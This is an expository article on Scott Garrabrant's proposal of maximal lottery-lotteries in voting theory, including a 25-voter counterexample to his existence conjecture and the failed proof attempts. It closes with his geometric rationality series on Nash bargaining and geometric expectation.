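# Scott Garrabrant's open problem in voting theory and geometric rationality

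## What is a maximal lottery-lottery, and why would anyone want one?

A maximal lottery-lottery is the central object of a voting system that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed on 17 October 2022, in four posts on the discussion forum LessWrong. Voters give every candidate a number. A first random draw then picks a lottery over the candidates, and a second picks the winner from that lottery. The proposal extends maximal lotteries, an older and much better understood system with only one draw. Garrabrant could not prove that the new system always yields an answer, and asked others to try in the last of the four posts, *Open Problem in Voting Theory*. In November 2022 Garrabrant began a second series, on "geometric rationality", which addresses related questions of fairness and power with a rule that is not majoritarian.

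### What goes in and what comes out

Garrabrant (2022), in *Voting Theory Introduction*, treats a voting system as a function from electorates to lotteries. An electorate, V, is a probability distribution over utility functions, each of which assigns every candidate a number from 0 to 1. A lottery is a probability distribution over candidates, and an ordinary election is the special case in which one candidate has probability 1. Only the proportions of voters matter, so doubling the size of every bloc leaves V unchanged.

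Voting theorists usually also assume that there are finitely many candidates and finitely many voters, and that all voters have equal weight. They use only the rankings that the voters' utilities imply, and they want a single certain winner. Garrabrant keeps the number of candidates finite throughout. He first drops the requirement of a certain winner, and later the restriction to rankings.

Four criteria matter below. The Condorcet criterion requires that a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority votes wins with certainty. Consistency requires that if two separate electorates produce the same result, the merged electorate produces it too. Participation requires that no voter does worse by voting than by staying home. Clone independence requires that adding near-copies of a candidate, which every voter ranks next to the original, doesn't change the other candidates'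 chances of winning.

No voting rule that elects a single candidate with certainty can satisfy both the Condorcet criterion and consistency. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. The majorities form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a, each by 4 votes to 2. Suppose the rule elects a; the cycle is symmetric, so the same argument works for b or c. Now add three voters, two with the ranking a, c, b and one with c, a, b. Among these three, a is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect a there too. Consistency then requires a to win among all nine voters, but the Condorcet criterion requires c to win, because c beats both a and b by 5 to 4.

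Young and Levenglick proved the general result in 1978, with an argument that used 13 voters. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) used computer search to find that, with three candidates and a slightly stronger form of consistency that also covers ties, the conflict is unavoidable with eight or more voters but avoidable with up to seven. The Condorcet criterion also conflicts with participation. Moulin showed in 1988 that with four or more candidates, every sure-winner rule satisfying the criterion sometimes rewards a voter for staying at home. According to Garrabrant, most voting theorists keep the Condorcet criterion and accept violations of consistency and participation.

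### Maximal lotteries

Allowing the result to be a lottery removes the clash. Given two lotteries A and B, draw a candidate a from A, a candidate b from B and a voter v from the electorate. A dominates B if

P(v(a) > v(b)) ≥ P(v(b) > v(a)),

that is, if the voter prefers A's candidate at least as often as the reverse. A maximal lottery is one that dominates every other lottery. Domination can run in circles, so it is not obvious that such a thing exists. It always does, and the proof is a game.

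In a two-player game, Alice and Bob each name a candidate. Alice's payoff is the probability that a random voter prefers her candidate to Bob's, minus the probability that the voter prefers Bob's to hers. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. With finitely many candidates, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are lotteries over candidates. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and Alice's equilibrium lottery earns her at least zero whatever Bob does. Her lottery therefore dominates every other lottery, because a random voter is at least as likely to prefer her candidate to Bob's as to prefer Bob's to hers.

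A five-voter election from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, shows the thing at work. Two voters rank a, b, c; two rank b, c, a; one ranks c, a, b. So a beats b by a margin of 1, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. A maximal lottery must at least break even against each candidate taken for certain:

- against a, the probability of c must be at least the probability of b;
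- against b, the probability of a must be at least three times that of c;
- against c, three times the probability of b must be at least that of a.

Together, these inequalities can only hold as equalities, so the only solution is 3/5 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/5 for c. In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the large margin between b and c gives a the highest probability.

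The Condorcet criterion follows from the definition. If c is a Condorcet winner, any lottery that gives other candidates a chance of winning loses to the lottery that always picks c. The two tie when the first lottery picks c, and more voters prefer c when it picks anyone else, so the first lottery is not maximal. Consistency also follows. If A dominates B in each of two electorates, it dominates B in the merged electorate, because a voter drawn from the merged electorate comes from one of the two, and the inequality holds in both.

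Maximal lotteries satisfy participation, but not in the sense Garrabrant's formula requires. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, by Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, proves an ordinal version: compared with staying home, voting is at least as likely to get a voter a better candidate as a worse one. Garrabrant's formula requires that voting not lower a voter's expected utility, and that can fail. In the example, if the two voters who rank a, b, c stay home, b wins outright. If they give a, b and c utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, staying home is worth 0.9 to each of them, while voting gets them the lottery above, worth 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. Voting gets them a better candidate more often than a worse one, but it lowers their expected utility. The lottery-lottery is meant to close this same gap between how often a voter does better and by how much.

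Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984, and economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have each since rediscovered them. The strongest argument for them is a theorem in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015). Assuming continuity and decisiveness, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both consistency and a strengthened clone independence, which also requires clones to divide their combined probability as they would in an election among themselves. Garrabrant relies on a variant from the same paper that replaces the strengthened condition with ordinary clone independence and the Condorcet criterion.

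That proof described electorates only by the fractions of voters holding each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, June 2026) extends the result to electorates with a finite number of individual voters. It uses a weaker continuity condition and allows real-valued probabilities, where the original allowed only rational ones. The Condorcet variant also holds in this setting, with a restriction to rational-valued rules. The paper also shows that the theorem in this setting needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates, since for any finite supply other rules can satisfy the axioms. The change is small for Garrabrant's purposes because his electorates are already distributions. It matters more for comparing the theorem with the rest of voting theory, which mostly counts individual voters.

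### The case for drawing a voter instead

The obvious alternative is random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. In the five-voter example, it elects a and b with probability 2/5 each and c with probability 1/5. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls deciding by a single randomly drawn vote democratic and egalitarian. Random dictatorship satisfies consistency and clone independence but fails the Condorcet criterion.

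The great merit of random dictatorship is that it gives no voter a reason to misreport a ranking. Gibbard proved in 1977 that it is the only such rule among those that never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. Maximal lotteries are safe from manipulation when a Condorcet winner exists. But Brandl and colleagues found in their comparison of lottery schemes that when every candidate loses to some other head to head, somebody can always gain by misreporting, as long as every possible ranking appears on some ballot.

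Garrabrant suggests choosing between maximal lotteries and random dictatorship by imagining an election with two candidates, where 51% of voters prefer the first. Someone who thinks the first candidate should win for certain should lean towards maximal lotteries, and someone who thinks that candidate should win with probability 51% should lean towards random dictatorship. The test is based on a view of democracy as a replacement for war, with each side's voting power proportional to the resources it could have brought to the fight. Maximal lotteries reproduce the war's result without the fighting if the stronger side would surely have won, while random dictatorship does so if each side would have won with probability proportional to its resources.

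The picture helps show what each rule assumes about power, but it gives no reason to think either assumption is just. Garrabrant also makes a practical argument for the majoritarian side. A single voter who wants a terrible candidate gives that candidate a real chance of winning under random dictatorship, but not under maximal lotteries. He also guessed, without checking, that maximal lotteries would give higher average utility. An older result supports this guess for two candidates. Fishburn and Gehrlein found in 1977 that simple majority rule gives higher expected voter satisfaction than the proportional lottery.

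### The anarchy election

Three voters are choosing a leader from among themselves. The voter who becomes leader gets utility 1, and the other two get 0. Their fourth option is to have no leader (anarchy), which gives each voter a small utility ε, where 0 < ε < 1/3.

In a vote between anarchy and any one of the three as leader, the would-be leader votes against anarchy and the other two vote for it, because they prefer ε to nothing. Anarchy wins every such contest 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the unique maximal lottery elects it with certainty. Yet all three would prefer to choose the leader at random from among themselves, with equal chances, because that gives each an expected utility of 1/3 instead of ε.

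The even draw is better than anarchy here because anarchy is worth so little to each voter. If life under a rival were ruinous, anarchy would be much higher on the scale from a voter's worst outcome to their best, and might well be the right choice. Suppose it gave everyone 1 − ε. Each ballot would have the same ranking as before (oneself first, anarchy second, the other two tied last), but the even draw would now be worse than anarchy for everybody. A rule that uses only rankings and treats the three voters alike must give the same result in both elections, so in at least one of them it passes over an option that all three prefer.

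Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969) showed, long before Garrabrant's posts, that a lottery can defeat a Condorcet winner. In its example, a "101 Club" of fifty football fans, fifty ballet fans and one fan of musical comedy must choose one entertainment for everyone. The football and ballet fans all think the musical only slightly better than their least favorite option. The musical is the Condorcet winner because it beats either alternative by 51 to 50, but a fifty-fifty lottery between football and ballet beats it by 100 to 1.

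Zeckhauser also saw that majority votes can form a cycle when lotteries are on the ballot. If the musical's only supporter prefers football to ballet, then 51 members prefer football for certain to the fifty-fifty lottery. Football then beats the lottery, the lottery beats the musical, and the musical beats football. Zeckhauser proved that whenever a lottery defeats the candidate who beats all the others, something else defeats the lottery.

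### Two draws

In their paper characterising maximal lotteries, Brandl and colleagues note that Zeckhauser's cycles disappear if one replaces a majority vote between lotteries with an *expected* majority, which draws a candidate from each lottery before asking voters which of the two they prefer. An unbeaten lottery then always exists, but the method elects anarchy. Garrabrant proposes treating every lottery as a candidate and taking the expected majority over those.

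A lottery-lottery is a probability distribution over lotteries. To compare two of them, we draw a lottery A from the first, a lottery B from the second, and a voter v. The voter prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, written v(A) for A and v(B) for B. The first lottery-lottery dominates the second if P(v(A) > v(B)) ≥ P(v(B) > v(A)), and a maximal lottery-lottery dominates every other. To run the election, we draw a lottery from the maximal lottery-lottery and then a candidate from that lottery.

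Voters thus average over the inner draw but not the outer one, and both parts of this rule are necessary. If they judged only the candidate finally drawn, the two layers would collapse into one, giving maximal lotteries again, and anarchy would win. If they averaged over both layers, every lottery-lottery would be worth the same to them as a single lottery, and majority preferences would run in circles again. In the leader election, the even draw loses 2 to 1 to a coin toss between the first two voters. The coin toss loses to a lottery giving the second voter 60% and the third 40%, which loses to one giving the first voter 30% and the third 70%. For any division that one majority likes, another majority can do better by cutting someone out.

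Each lottery in this election can be described by the three voters' chances of leading. One maximal lottery-lottery picks a point uniformly at random along the perimeter of the triangle with corners (2/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). Each voter's chance of leading is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3. Suppose a voter's utility from a rival lottery is y. That voter prefers the rival with probability 3y/2 (or 1, if y is above 2/3) and the triangle's lottery otherwise, so the triangle has a net advantage of at least 1 − 3y. Averaged over the three voters, the advantage is at least 1 minus the sum of their utilities from the rival. That sum is exactly 1 for a lottery among leaders and only 3ε for anarchy, so the advantage is never negative, and it is strictly positive against anarchy.

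Over both draws, each voter has a 1/3 chance of leading, the same as in the even draw that everybody wanted. Putting all the probability on the even draw itself would fail, because the coin toss beats it.

### What voters have to supply

If voters follow expected utility theory, a ballot for lottery-lotteries needs only one number per candidate, the voter's utility for that candidate. These utilities determine the voter's preferences over all lotteries. Unlike a system that adds up utilities, this one doesn't require anyone to decide whether one person's 0.7 equals another's. Domination uses only each voter's own comparison of A with B, so stretching or shifting one voter's whole scale changes nothing. Zeckhauser made the same point in 1969, that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not require comparing utilities between people.

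Two difficulties remain. First, people do not reliably follow expected utility theory. Brandl and colleagues, in their work on participation, cite experiments in which people's choices systematically violate its axioms. A voter who chooses this way has no single set of utilities to report. Second, voters may lie. Under score voting, where the highest total wins, they have an incentive to push every score to 0 or 1. Garrabrant did not know whether lottery-lotteries create a similar incentive. Since even maximal lotteries can be manipulated, it would be surprising if a system that uses more information from each ballot were immune. The anarchy election is a good reason to want this information but does not show that voters would report it truthfully.

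### Two new criteria and a correction

Garrabrant defends maximal lottery-lotteries with a criterion called lottery independence. Adding a new "candidate" that stands for a fixed lottery over the existing ones should not change anyone's final chance of election, given that if the new candidate wins, the winner is drawn from that lottery. Maximal lotteries fail this criterion badly. In the leader election, an even draw among the would-be leaders, added as a candidate, beats anarchy 3 to 0 and each would-be leader 2 to 1, so the result changes from certain anarchy to a random leader. Maximal lottery-lotteries meet the criterion because every such lottery is already an option, so adding it again makes no difference.

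Maximal lottery-lotteries fail the Condorcet criterion, since anarchy no longer wins. That criterion is usually the first thing Garrabrant checks in a voting system, but he argues that it was always too strong. He replaces it with the lottery Condorcet criterion, under which a candidate who would beat every other lottery in a one-on-one vote should win for certain. Zeckhauser was looking for this kind of sure winner in 1969. In the simplest case he worked out, a left-winger and a right-winger each score a compromise from 0 (their worst option) to 100 (their best), and a third voter likes the compromise best. If the two scores add up to more than 100, no lottery between the extremes can beat the compromise. If the left-winger gives it 40 and the right-winger gives it 20, any lottery between the extremes that gives the left option a 40% to 80% chance beats it.

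Maximal lottery-lotteries satisfy the new criterion by the same argument that shows maximal lotteries satisfy the old one, with lotteries in place of candidates. Any candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters automatically meets the new criterion's condition, so the system is still majoritarian, and some readers objected to this.

Garrabrant first conjectured that lottery-lotteries are the only system satisfying lottery independence, the lottery Condorcet criterion and consistency, but later added a correction saying that the system may not be consistent. He had reasoned that lottery-lotteries are just maximal lotteries over a larger set of candidates and so inherit their properties. If the same lottery-lottery is maximal for two electorates, it is also maximal for the merged one. But consistency concerns the candidates' final probabilities, and different lottery-lotteries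 can produce the same final probabilities. For example, putting half the weight on "a for certain" and half on "b for certain" gives the same final probabilities as putting all the weight on a fifty-fifty lottery between a and b, though voters compare the two quite differently. Two electorates could therefore agree on every candidate's final probability while having no maximal lottery-lottery in common, and the original argument would not show that the merged electorate keeps those probabilities.

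Garrabrant identified a gap in the proof but gave no example of an actual failure. He suggested that a weaker form of consistency or a stronger form of participation might save the characterisation. The inherited argument for participation shows only that voters who turn out prefer the lottery drawn at least as often as the reverse. As the five-voter election showed for maximal lotteries, that does not guarantee them a higher expected utility.

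## Does a maximal lottery-lottery always exist?

Maximal lottery-lotteries do not always exist. Garrabrant conjectured in 2022 that every electorate has one, and several people tried to prove it in the comments under *Open Problem in Voting Theory*. A later commenter on LessWrong disproved the conjecture with an electorate of 25 voters choosing among three candidates. AI found most of the disproof, and the commenter has posted a version in Lean, a programming language that checks formal proofs.

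The conjecture was that for any finite set of candidates and any electorate V, some lottery-lottery M dominates every other lottery-lottery. Testing M against single lotteries is enough, because its result against a rival lottery-lottery is an average of its results against the lotteries the rival might draw. The conjecture is true for two candidates, because the one with more supporters beats every other lottery, and if they have equal support, all lotteries tie. It could therefore fail only with three or more candidates.

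### Why the finite proof stops

Suppose the rules permit only a finite list of lotteries. The game used to prove that maximal lotteries exist still works if Alice and Bob name lotteries from the list instead of candidates. The game has an equilibrium because the list is finite, and Alice's equilibrium strategy is a lottery-lottery that dominates every other lottery-lottery built from the list.

Games with infinitely many options may have no equilibrium. If Alice and Bob each name a whole number and the larger number wins, every strategy loses to one that names larger numbers. Unlike the set of whole numbers, the set of all lotteries is compact, which means it is bounded and includes its edges. With three candidates, it is a filled triangle, and each corner is a lottery that one candidate is certain to win. A game on a compact set always has an equilibrium if the payoffs are continuous, meaning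 that a small enough change in strategy changes the payoff only slightly.

In this game, a small change in a lottery can make the payoffs jump. With a single voter, Alice earns 1 if the voter likes her lottery even slightly more than Bob's, 0 if the voter is indifferent, and −1 if the voter likes hers even slightly less. Auctions have similar jumps, since a tiny change in a bid can change who wins, and economists have proved existence theorems for many such games. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched that literature and found nothing they could apply. The conjecture is false, so no theorem could have covered every electorate.

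### Computing on a grid

The finite result still gives a usable voting system. Garrabrant suggests permitting only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for some large n. With three candidates, n = 30 gives a triangular grid of 496 lotteries and n = 40 gives 861. A standard linear programming solver can find the equilibrium, and Garrabrant reached n = 45 with a few minutes of computation.

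The test election had three voters with utilities in general position, meaning without coincidences such as ties. For an odd number of such voters, the equilibrium on each grid is unique. At n = 30 the three candidates won with probabilities 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323, and at n = 40 with probabilities 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320. Garrabrant called this slight evidence that the results converge as the grid gets finer, and guessed that the limit was a maximal lottery-lottery. Convergence of the winning probabilities would not prove that guess, because the limiting lottery-lottery could still lose to another one.

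In the picture at n = 30, probability is scattered over much of the triangle in irregular clumps with gaps between them, and few points have more than about 2% each. Garrabrant guessed that the limit is usually a fractal, unless it elects one candidate for certain. The intuition is that an equilibrium has to balance many constraints, some of which would require probability outside the triangle, where there are no lotteries. Cutting that probability off at the edge upsets the balance inside, and the corrections spread inwards. Garrabrant expected a fractal limit to make a proof harder, because there would probably be no simple formula to check.

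Using a grid also loses exact lottery independence, which was part of what made the second draw attractive. Adding a fixed lottery as a new candidate introduces mixtures of that lottery with the old candidates, and these can fall between the old grid points. The method still elects a lottery Condorcet winner for certain, since a candidate who beats every lottery beats those on the grid.

### Voters as battlefields

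Some elections have simple solutions, which the Colonel Blotto game helps to find. In this game, two officers each divide one unit of troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, equal forces split it, and each officer tries to win as many battlefields as possible.

To turn an election with equally weighted voters into a game of this type, Garrabrant treats each voter as a battlefield and each utility as a number of troops. If an officer chooses a candidate worth 0.7 to a voter, 0.7 units go to that voter's battlefield. Choosing a lottery places the weighted average of its candidates' troops on each battlefield, so the officers can choose any weighted average of the candidates' allocations.

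The anarchy election is almost exactly the original game. Lotteries among the three would-be leaders correspond to all the ways of dividing one unit among three battlefields, while anarchy corresponds to putting only ε on each. Under the triangle-shaped solution in the previous section, the force on each battlefield is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2/3, and no rival wins more than half the battlefields on average.

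The proof used only the distribution of troops on each battlefield separately, so any other lottery-lottery with the same three distributions is also maximal. One example is the mirror image of the first triangle, with corners (1/3, 2/3, 0), (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 0, 1/3). So a maximal lottery-lottery is not always unique, though both of these elect each leader with probability 1/3.

### The counterexample

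The 25 voters form four blocs, with these utilities for candidates x, y and z:

| Voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Candidate z is the Condorcet winner. It beats both x and y by 9 votes to 8, with 8 voters indifferent each time. But z is not a lottery Condorcet winner, because a lottery with a 40% chance of x and a 60% chance of y beats it by 16 to 9. The first bloc prefers the lottery because it gives them some chance of x, and the third prefers it because it gives them an expected utility of 0.6 instead of 0.5.

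The margin of A over B is the number of votes for A minus the number for B. If a lottery-lottery M were maximal, its average margin over every rival would be at least zero, and so would any sum of those averages with positive weights. The disproof uses five rivals and five positive weights for which the weighted sum of A's margins over the rivals is negative for *every* lottery A. The sum is therefore also negative when averaged over the lotteries M draws, so M cannot be maximal.

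Write q for an even draw between x and z, and p for an even draw between x and y. The rivals and their weights are:

- z itself, with weight 57;
- z nudged towards the lottery (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), with weight 4;
- q itself, with weight 43;
- q nudged towards z, with weight 26;
- p nudged towards the lottery (0, 1/4, 3/4), with weight 6.

A nudge is a vanishingly small move that only breaks ties. If a voter is indifferent between A and z, moving z slightly can create a preference, but a small enough move does not change any strict preference. As the nudge shrinks, M's average margin over the nudged rival approaches a limit, which could not be negative if M were maximal.

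The six types of lottery that come closest to breaking even are below. The middle columns give A's margin over each rival.

| A | z | z nudged | q | q nudged | p nudged | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | −7 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −1 |
| Strictly between z and q | −1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | −7 | −2 |
| q | −1 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| z above 1/2, with more y than x but some x | 7 | 7 | −7 | −7 | 9 | −2 |
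| p | −1 | −9 | −1 | 7 | −9 | −8 |
| x above 1/2 but ahead of y by less than 1/2, with some z | −9 | −9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | −12 |

Every other lottery has a sum of −24 or less. Voters' preferences between a lottery and these rivals change only along a few straight lines in the triangle, so there are finitely many cases. The commenter's script covers them all by checking the 45 lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/8.

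The same numbers also rule out a weaker claim than the conjecture, that lottery-lotteries can come as close as one likes to never losing. The weighted sum is always −1 or less and the weights add up to 136, so every lottery-lottery loses to some lottery by an average of more than 1/137 of a vote out of 25, or about 0.03% of the electorate. The loss therefore cannot shrink to zero on finer grids, and Garrabrant's guess that the grid solutions approach a maximal lottery-lottery is false in general.

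Maximal lottery-lotteries may still exist for most elections. In the counterexample, three of the four blocs are indifferent between two of the candidates, whereas the voters in Garrabrant's computation were in general position. The counterexample does not settle whether maximal lottery-lotteries exist for every electorate without such ties.

### The attempted proofs

All the attempts from the comments had to deal with the jump at indifference. The most ambitious used a learning process to build a sequence of lottery-lotteries, each chosen to do well against the earlier ones, with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. A standard argument from learning theory shows that a rival can keep beating the sequence by a fixed margin only if the rival's entropy is negative infinity, so no rival with smoothly spread probability can do it. The proof then needed to show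 that any lottery-lottery that loses to some rival also loses to a smoothly spread one, and that the sequence has a limit that does as well against rivals as the sequence does.

Garrabrant doubted that the step about spread rivals holds at the edges of the triangle. If 90% of voters care only about keeping out candidate X, a lottery that gives X no chance cannot lose to anything spread over the whole triangle, since nearly every lottery drawn from such a spread gives X some chance. The proof's author fixed this by treating each possible set of candidates separately and spreading probability only over lotteries among that set. No one in the discussion refuted the repaired step.

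A sequence of lotteries can come as close as one likes to breaking even against a rival while its limit loses. Suppose one voter wants only X and another wants only Y. The rival picks Z half the time, and otherwise a random lottery between X and Y. Against it, consider a sequence of lotteries between X and Y in which the probability of X approaches 1 but never reaches it. The chance of winning the first voter approaches 1, and these lotteries win the second voter whenever the rival picks Z, because a tiny chance of Y is better than none. Their score therefore approaches 3/4. The limit is X for certain, which the second voter likes no better than Z, so it scores only 5/8 if ties count as half. With two more voters who want only Z, the sequence's score approaches 1/2, which is breaking even, but the limit scores 7/16.

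A second example was worse for the proof. One voter wants only X. The second values X at 2, Y at 3 and Z at 0, and the third values X at 2, Y at 0 and Z at 3. Each term of the sequence puts a third of its weight on X, a third on a lottery giving Y slightly more than a 2/3 chance and Z the rest, and a third on the same lottery with Y and Z swapped. Against X for certain, each term wins 2/9 of the comparisons and loses 4/9. In the limit the larger chance in each lottery is exactly 2/3, so the two voters who had narrowly preferred those lotteries to X become indifferent, and all the wins turn into ties. The limit therefore loses to X by 4/9, although no lottery close to X beats the late terms of the sequence by more than 3/9. The proof's author retracted it because it needed a loss about as large as the limit's to occur earlier in the sequence, against some lottery close to X.

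Another commenter proposed weakening the definition so that M qualifies if voters strictly prefer each rival at most half the time, even if M wins less often than it loses. Such an M always exists. On each grid, the solution loses to any rival on the grid at most half the time. A voter who strictly prefers the rival in the limit must already have done so shortly before it, so taking the limit can turn losses into ties but cannot create new losses. The probability of a loss therefore cannot jump upwards, and a limit of grid solutions meets the condition. Someone replied that the argument worked but the condition was too weak. If every voter has the same favourite, a lottery-lottery could pick that candidate half the time and anything at all the other half, and still pass. The proposer then suggested lowering the permitted rate of losses as far as possible in each election. That fixes the unanimous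 case, where the rate can fall to zero, but nobody showed that the result keeps the properties that made lottery-lotteries attractive. According to *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, which proves existence under a different change of definition, the people working on the original problem had given up by early November 2022.

A further attempt reduced the problem to the Stably-Good-Response Conjecture. Every rival has a reply that does not lose to it, namely the rival itself. The conjecture is that, for any positive margin, however small, every rival also has a reply that loses by no more than that margin even if the rival shifts slightly. If this were true, finitely many replies would cover all possible rivals by compactness, and those replies could be combined, using the minimax theorem for finite games, into lottery-lotteries that come arbitrarily close to never losing.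 The reduction is sound, but the 25-voter electorate has no such lottery-lotteries, so the conjecture is also false.

### Blurring the electorate

One proposal that partly survives replaces each voter with a group of voters whose utilities differ slightly, finds a maximal lottery-lottery for this new electorate, and then shrinks the differences to zero. Since only the candidates' chances of winning matter in the end, the proposal takes the limit of those chances and leaves open whether the limiting lottery-lottery is maximal.

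A blurred electorate always has a maximal lottery-lottery, but the proposer's argument for this is not quite right because it assumes that blurring makes the payoffs continuous. The payoffs still jump, though only where the two lotteries are identical. If 60% of voters prefer x to y, a lottery with slightly more x than its rival wins by 20 percentage points however small the difference, and the payoff falls to zero only when the lotteries are identical. A limit M of grid solutions can be shown to be a maximal lottery-lottery despite these jumps.

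The jump matters only for a rival B to which M gives positive probability. If B leaves the winner to chance, we can move slightly away from B in two opposite directions. M does not lose to the lotteries on either side, and the effects of the jump cancel, so M does not lose to B. If B elects one candidate for certain, then either that candidate beats every other lottery, and electing them for certain is maximal, or moving in some direction from B makes at least as many voters gain as lose. In the second case, M does not lose to lotteries a short distance in that direction, and the jump can only help M when we move back to B, so M does not lose to B.

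So even the 25-voter electorate, which has no maximal lottery-lottery, gains one after any amount of blurring. The limiting chances also satisfy a version of the lottery Condorcet criterion. If a candidate beats every other lottery, and still does under all sufficiently small blurs, then each of those blurred elections picks that candidate with certainty, and so does the limit.

Different sequences of blurs might lead to different limits. The proposer suggested taking the centre of the set of all possible limits and hoped that this would restore lottery independence, reasoning that adding a lottery as a candidate only maps one such set onto another. But a map that removes a dimension need not send centre to centre. If we flatten a triangle onto its base, for example, the triangle's centre need not land on the midpoint of the base. The blurred system always has something to elect from, but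 there is still no proof that it satisfies lottery independence, the property Garrabrant had wanted from the second draw.

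## What is geometric rationality, and what does it say about agents?

Garrabrant's second series of posts began on 21 November 2022, when nobody yet knew whether maximal lottery-lotteries always exist. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) gives that name to a group of techniques for bargaining, betting and learning that all tend to maximise the same kind of average. Maximising this average usually gives a party with 49% of the weight a share of what it wants, whereas majority rule could give it nothing.

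### The geometric expectation

An ordinary expectation multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds up the results. A geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G(f) = f(x₁)^p₁ × f(x₂)^p₂ × …

The geometric expectation equals the exponential of the expected logarithm, so maximising it is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm. For two equally likely values, it is the square root of their product. For a given average, it is lower when the values are unequal. For example, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3. If either value is zero, the result is zero.

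Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing where to live together. Atlanta is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob, while Boston is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. If the two have equal weight, we can compare the products, which are 0.05 for Atlanta and 0.06 for Boston. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by ten, both products grow tenfold and Boston stays ahead. The order of the sums does change, since Atlanta leads by 0.6 to 0.5 before the change and Boston leads by 3.2 to 1.5 after it. In general, multiplying one person's utilities by k multiplies every option's geometric expectation by k^p, where p is that person's weight, so the order of the options cannot change.

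Adding a constant to someone's utilities can change how the method ranks the options, so each person needs a fixed zero point, such as what they would get if the parties failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the weighted product of everyone's gains over their zero points. Lotteries over feasible outcomes are feasible too. For Alice and Bob, the solution is a lottery with a 5/12 chance of Atlanta and a 7/12 chance of Boston. It is worth 0.325 to Alice and about 0.217 to Bob, and the product, 0.070, is higher than for either city.

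### Where utilitarians and egalitarians agree

In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) argues for this solution by imagining people who have forgotten who they are. A utilitarian maximises the average of everyone's expected utilities, weighted by the chance of being each person, while an egalitarian maximises the expected utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a way to compare one person's units with another's. If the units are badly chosen, the utilitarian gives everything to Cookie Monster, who gets an enormous number of units of utility from each cookie, and the egalitarian gives everything to Oscar the Grouch, whose utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a unit.

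Suppose we know the weights and the zero points but not the units, and that some choice gives everyone more than zero. There is then a choice of units for which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can recommend the same action. The proof runs as follows:

1. Start with any units and find the action that maximises the expected logarithm of utility. Everyone gets a positive amount, because a zero would make the product zero.
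2. Rescale each person's utility so that this action gives everyone exactly 1. Rescaling does not change which action maximises the expected logarithm.
3. Suppose some other action gave a weighted average of 1 + ε. Mixing in a small probability of that action would raise the average. Near 1, a small change in utility changes its logarithm by almost the same amount, so the expected logarithm would rise too. But it was already at its maximum. The utilitarian therefore cannot get an average above 1.
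4. If an action gave everyone at least 1 and somebody more, the average would exceed 1, which step 3 rules out. The egalitarian therefore cannot do better than giving everyone exactly 1.

In the new units, Atlanta is worth about 1.54 to Alice and 0.46 to Bob, and Boston is worth about 0.62 to Alice and 1.38 to Bob. Each city's total is 2, so the utilitarian is indifferent between the cities and all lotteries over them. The egalitarian picks the lottery with a 5/12 chance of Atlanta, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1.

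Garrabrant first claimed that the solution was almost unique, but corrected this after a reader, Caspar Oesterheld, pointed out that the proof showed only that a solution exists. If egalitarianism means making the worst-off person as well off as possible, several choices of units may work. Take three people with equal weights, where the first can have up to 1 and the other two share a budget b² + c² ≤ 1. If the first person's units make their utility tiny, they are always the worst off, and almost any division between the other two counts as egalitarian. We can then choose units for those two that make the same division utilitarian. If egalitarianism also requires everyone to have the same utility, the solution is unique, apart from multiplying all the units by a common factor. Garrabrant left open what happens under an intermediate version, which helps the worst off first and then whoever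 can still gain.

The result explains why someone drawn to both ideals might accept Nash bargaining, but it does not establish a true exchange rate between Alice's and Bob's utilities. The units come from the solution, so they depend on which options are available. Adding another city could change them, which is how the couple will later break a standard axiom of rational choice.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

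The same formula works when the parties are hypotheses instead of people. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and it assigns a total probability of 0.7 to hypotheses under which left is best and 0.3 to hypotheses under which right is best. If the agent goes left with probability p, the geometric expectation, over hypotheses, of its chance of taking the best action is p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3. This is highest at p = 0.7, whereas the ordinary expectation, 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), is highest at p = 1.

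Matching probabilities in this way is Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and takes the action that hypothesis implies is best. Random dictatorship similarly draws a voter at random and chooses that voter's favorite option.

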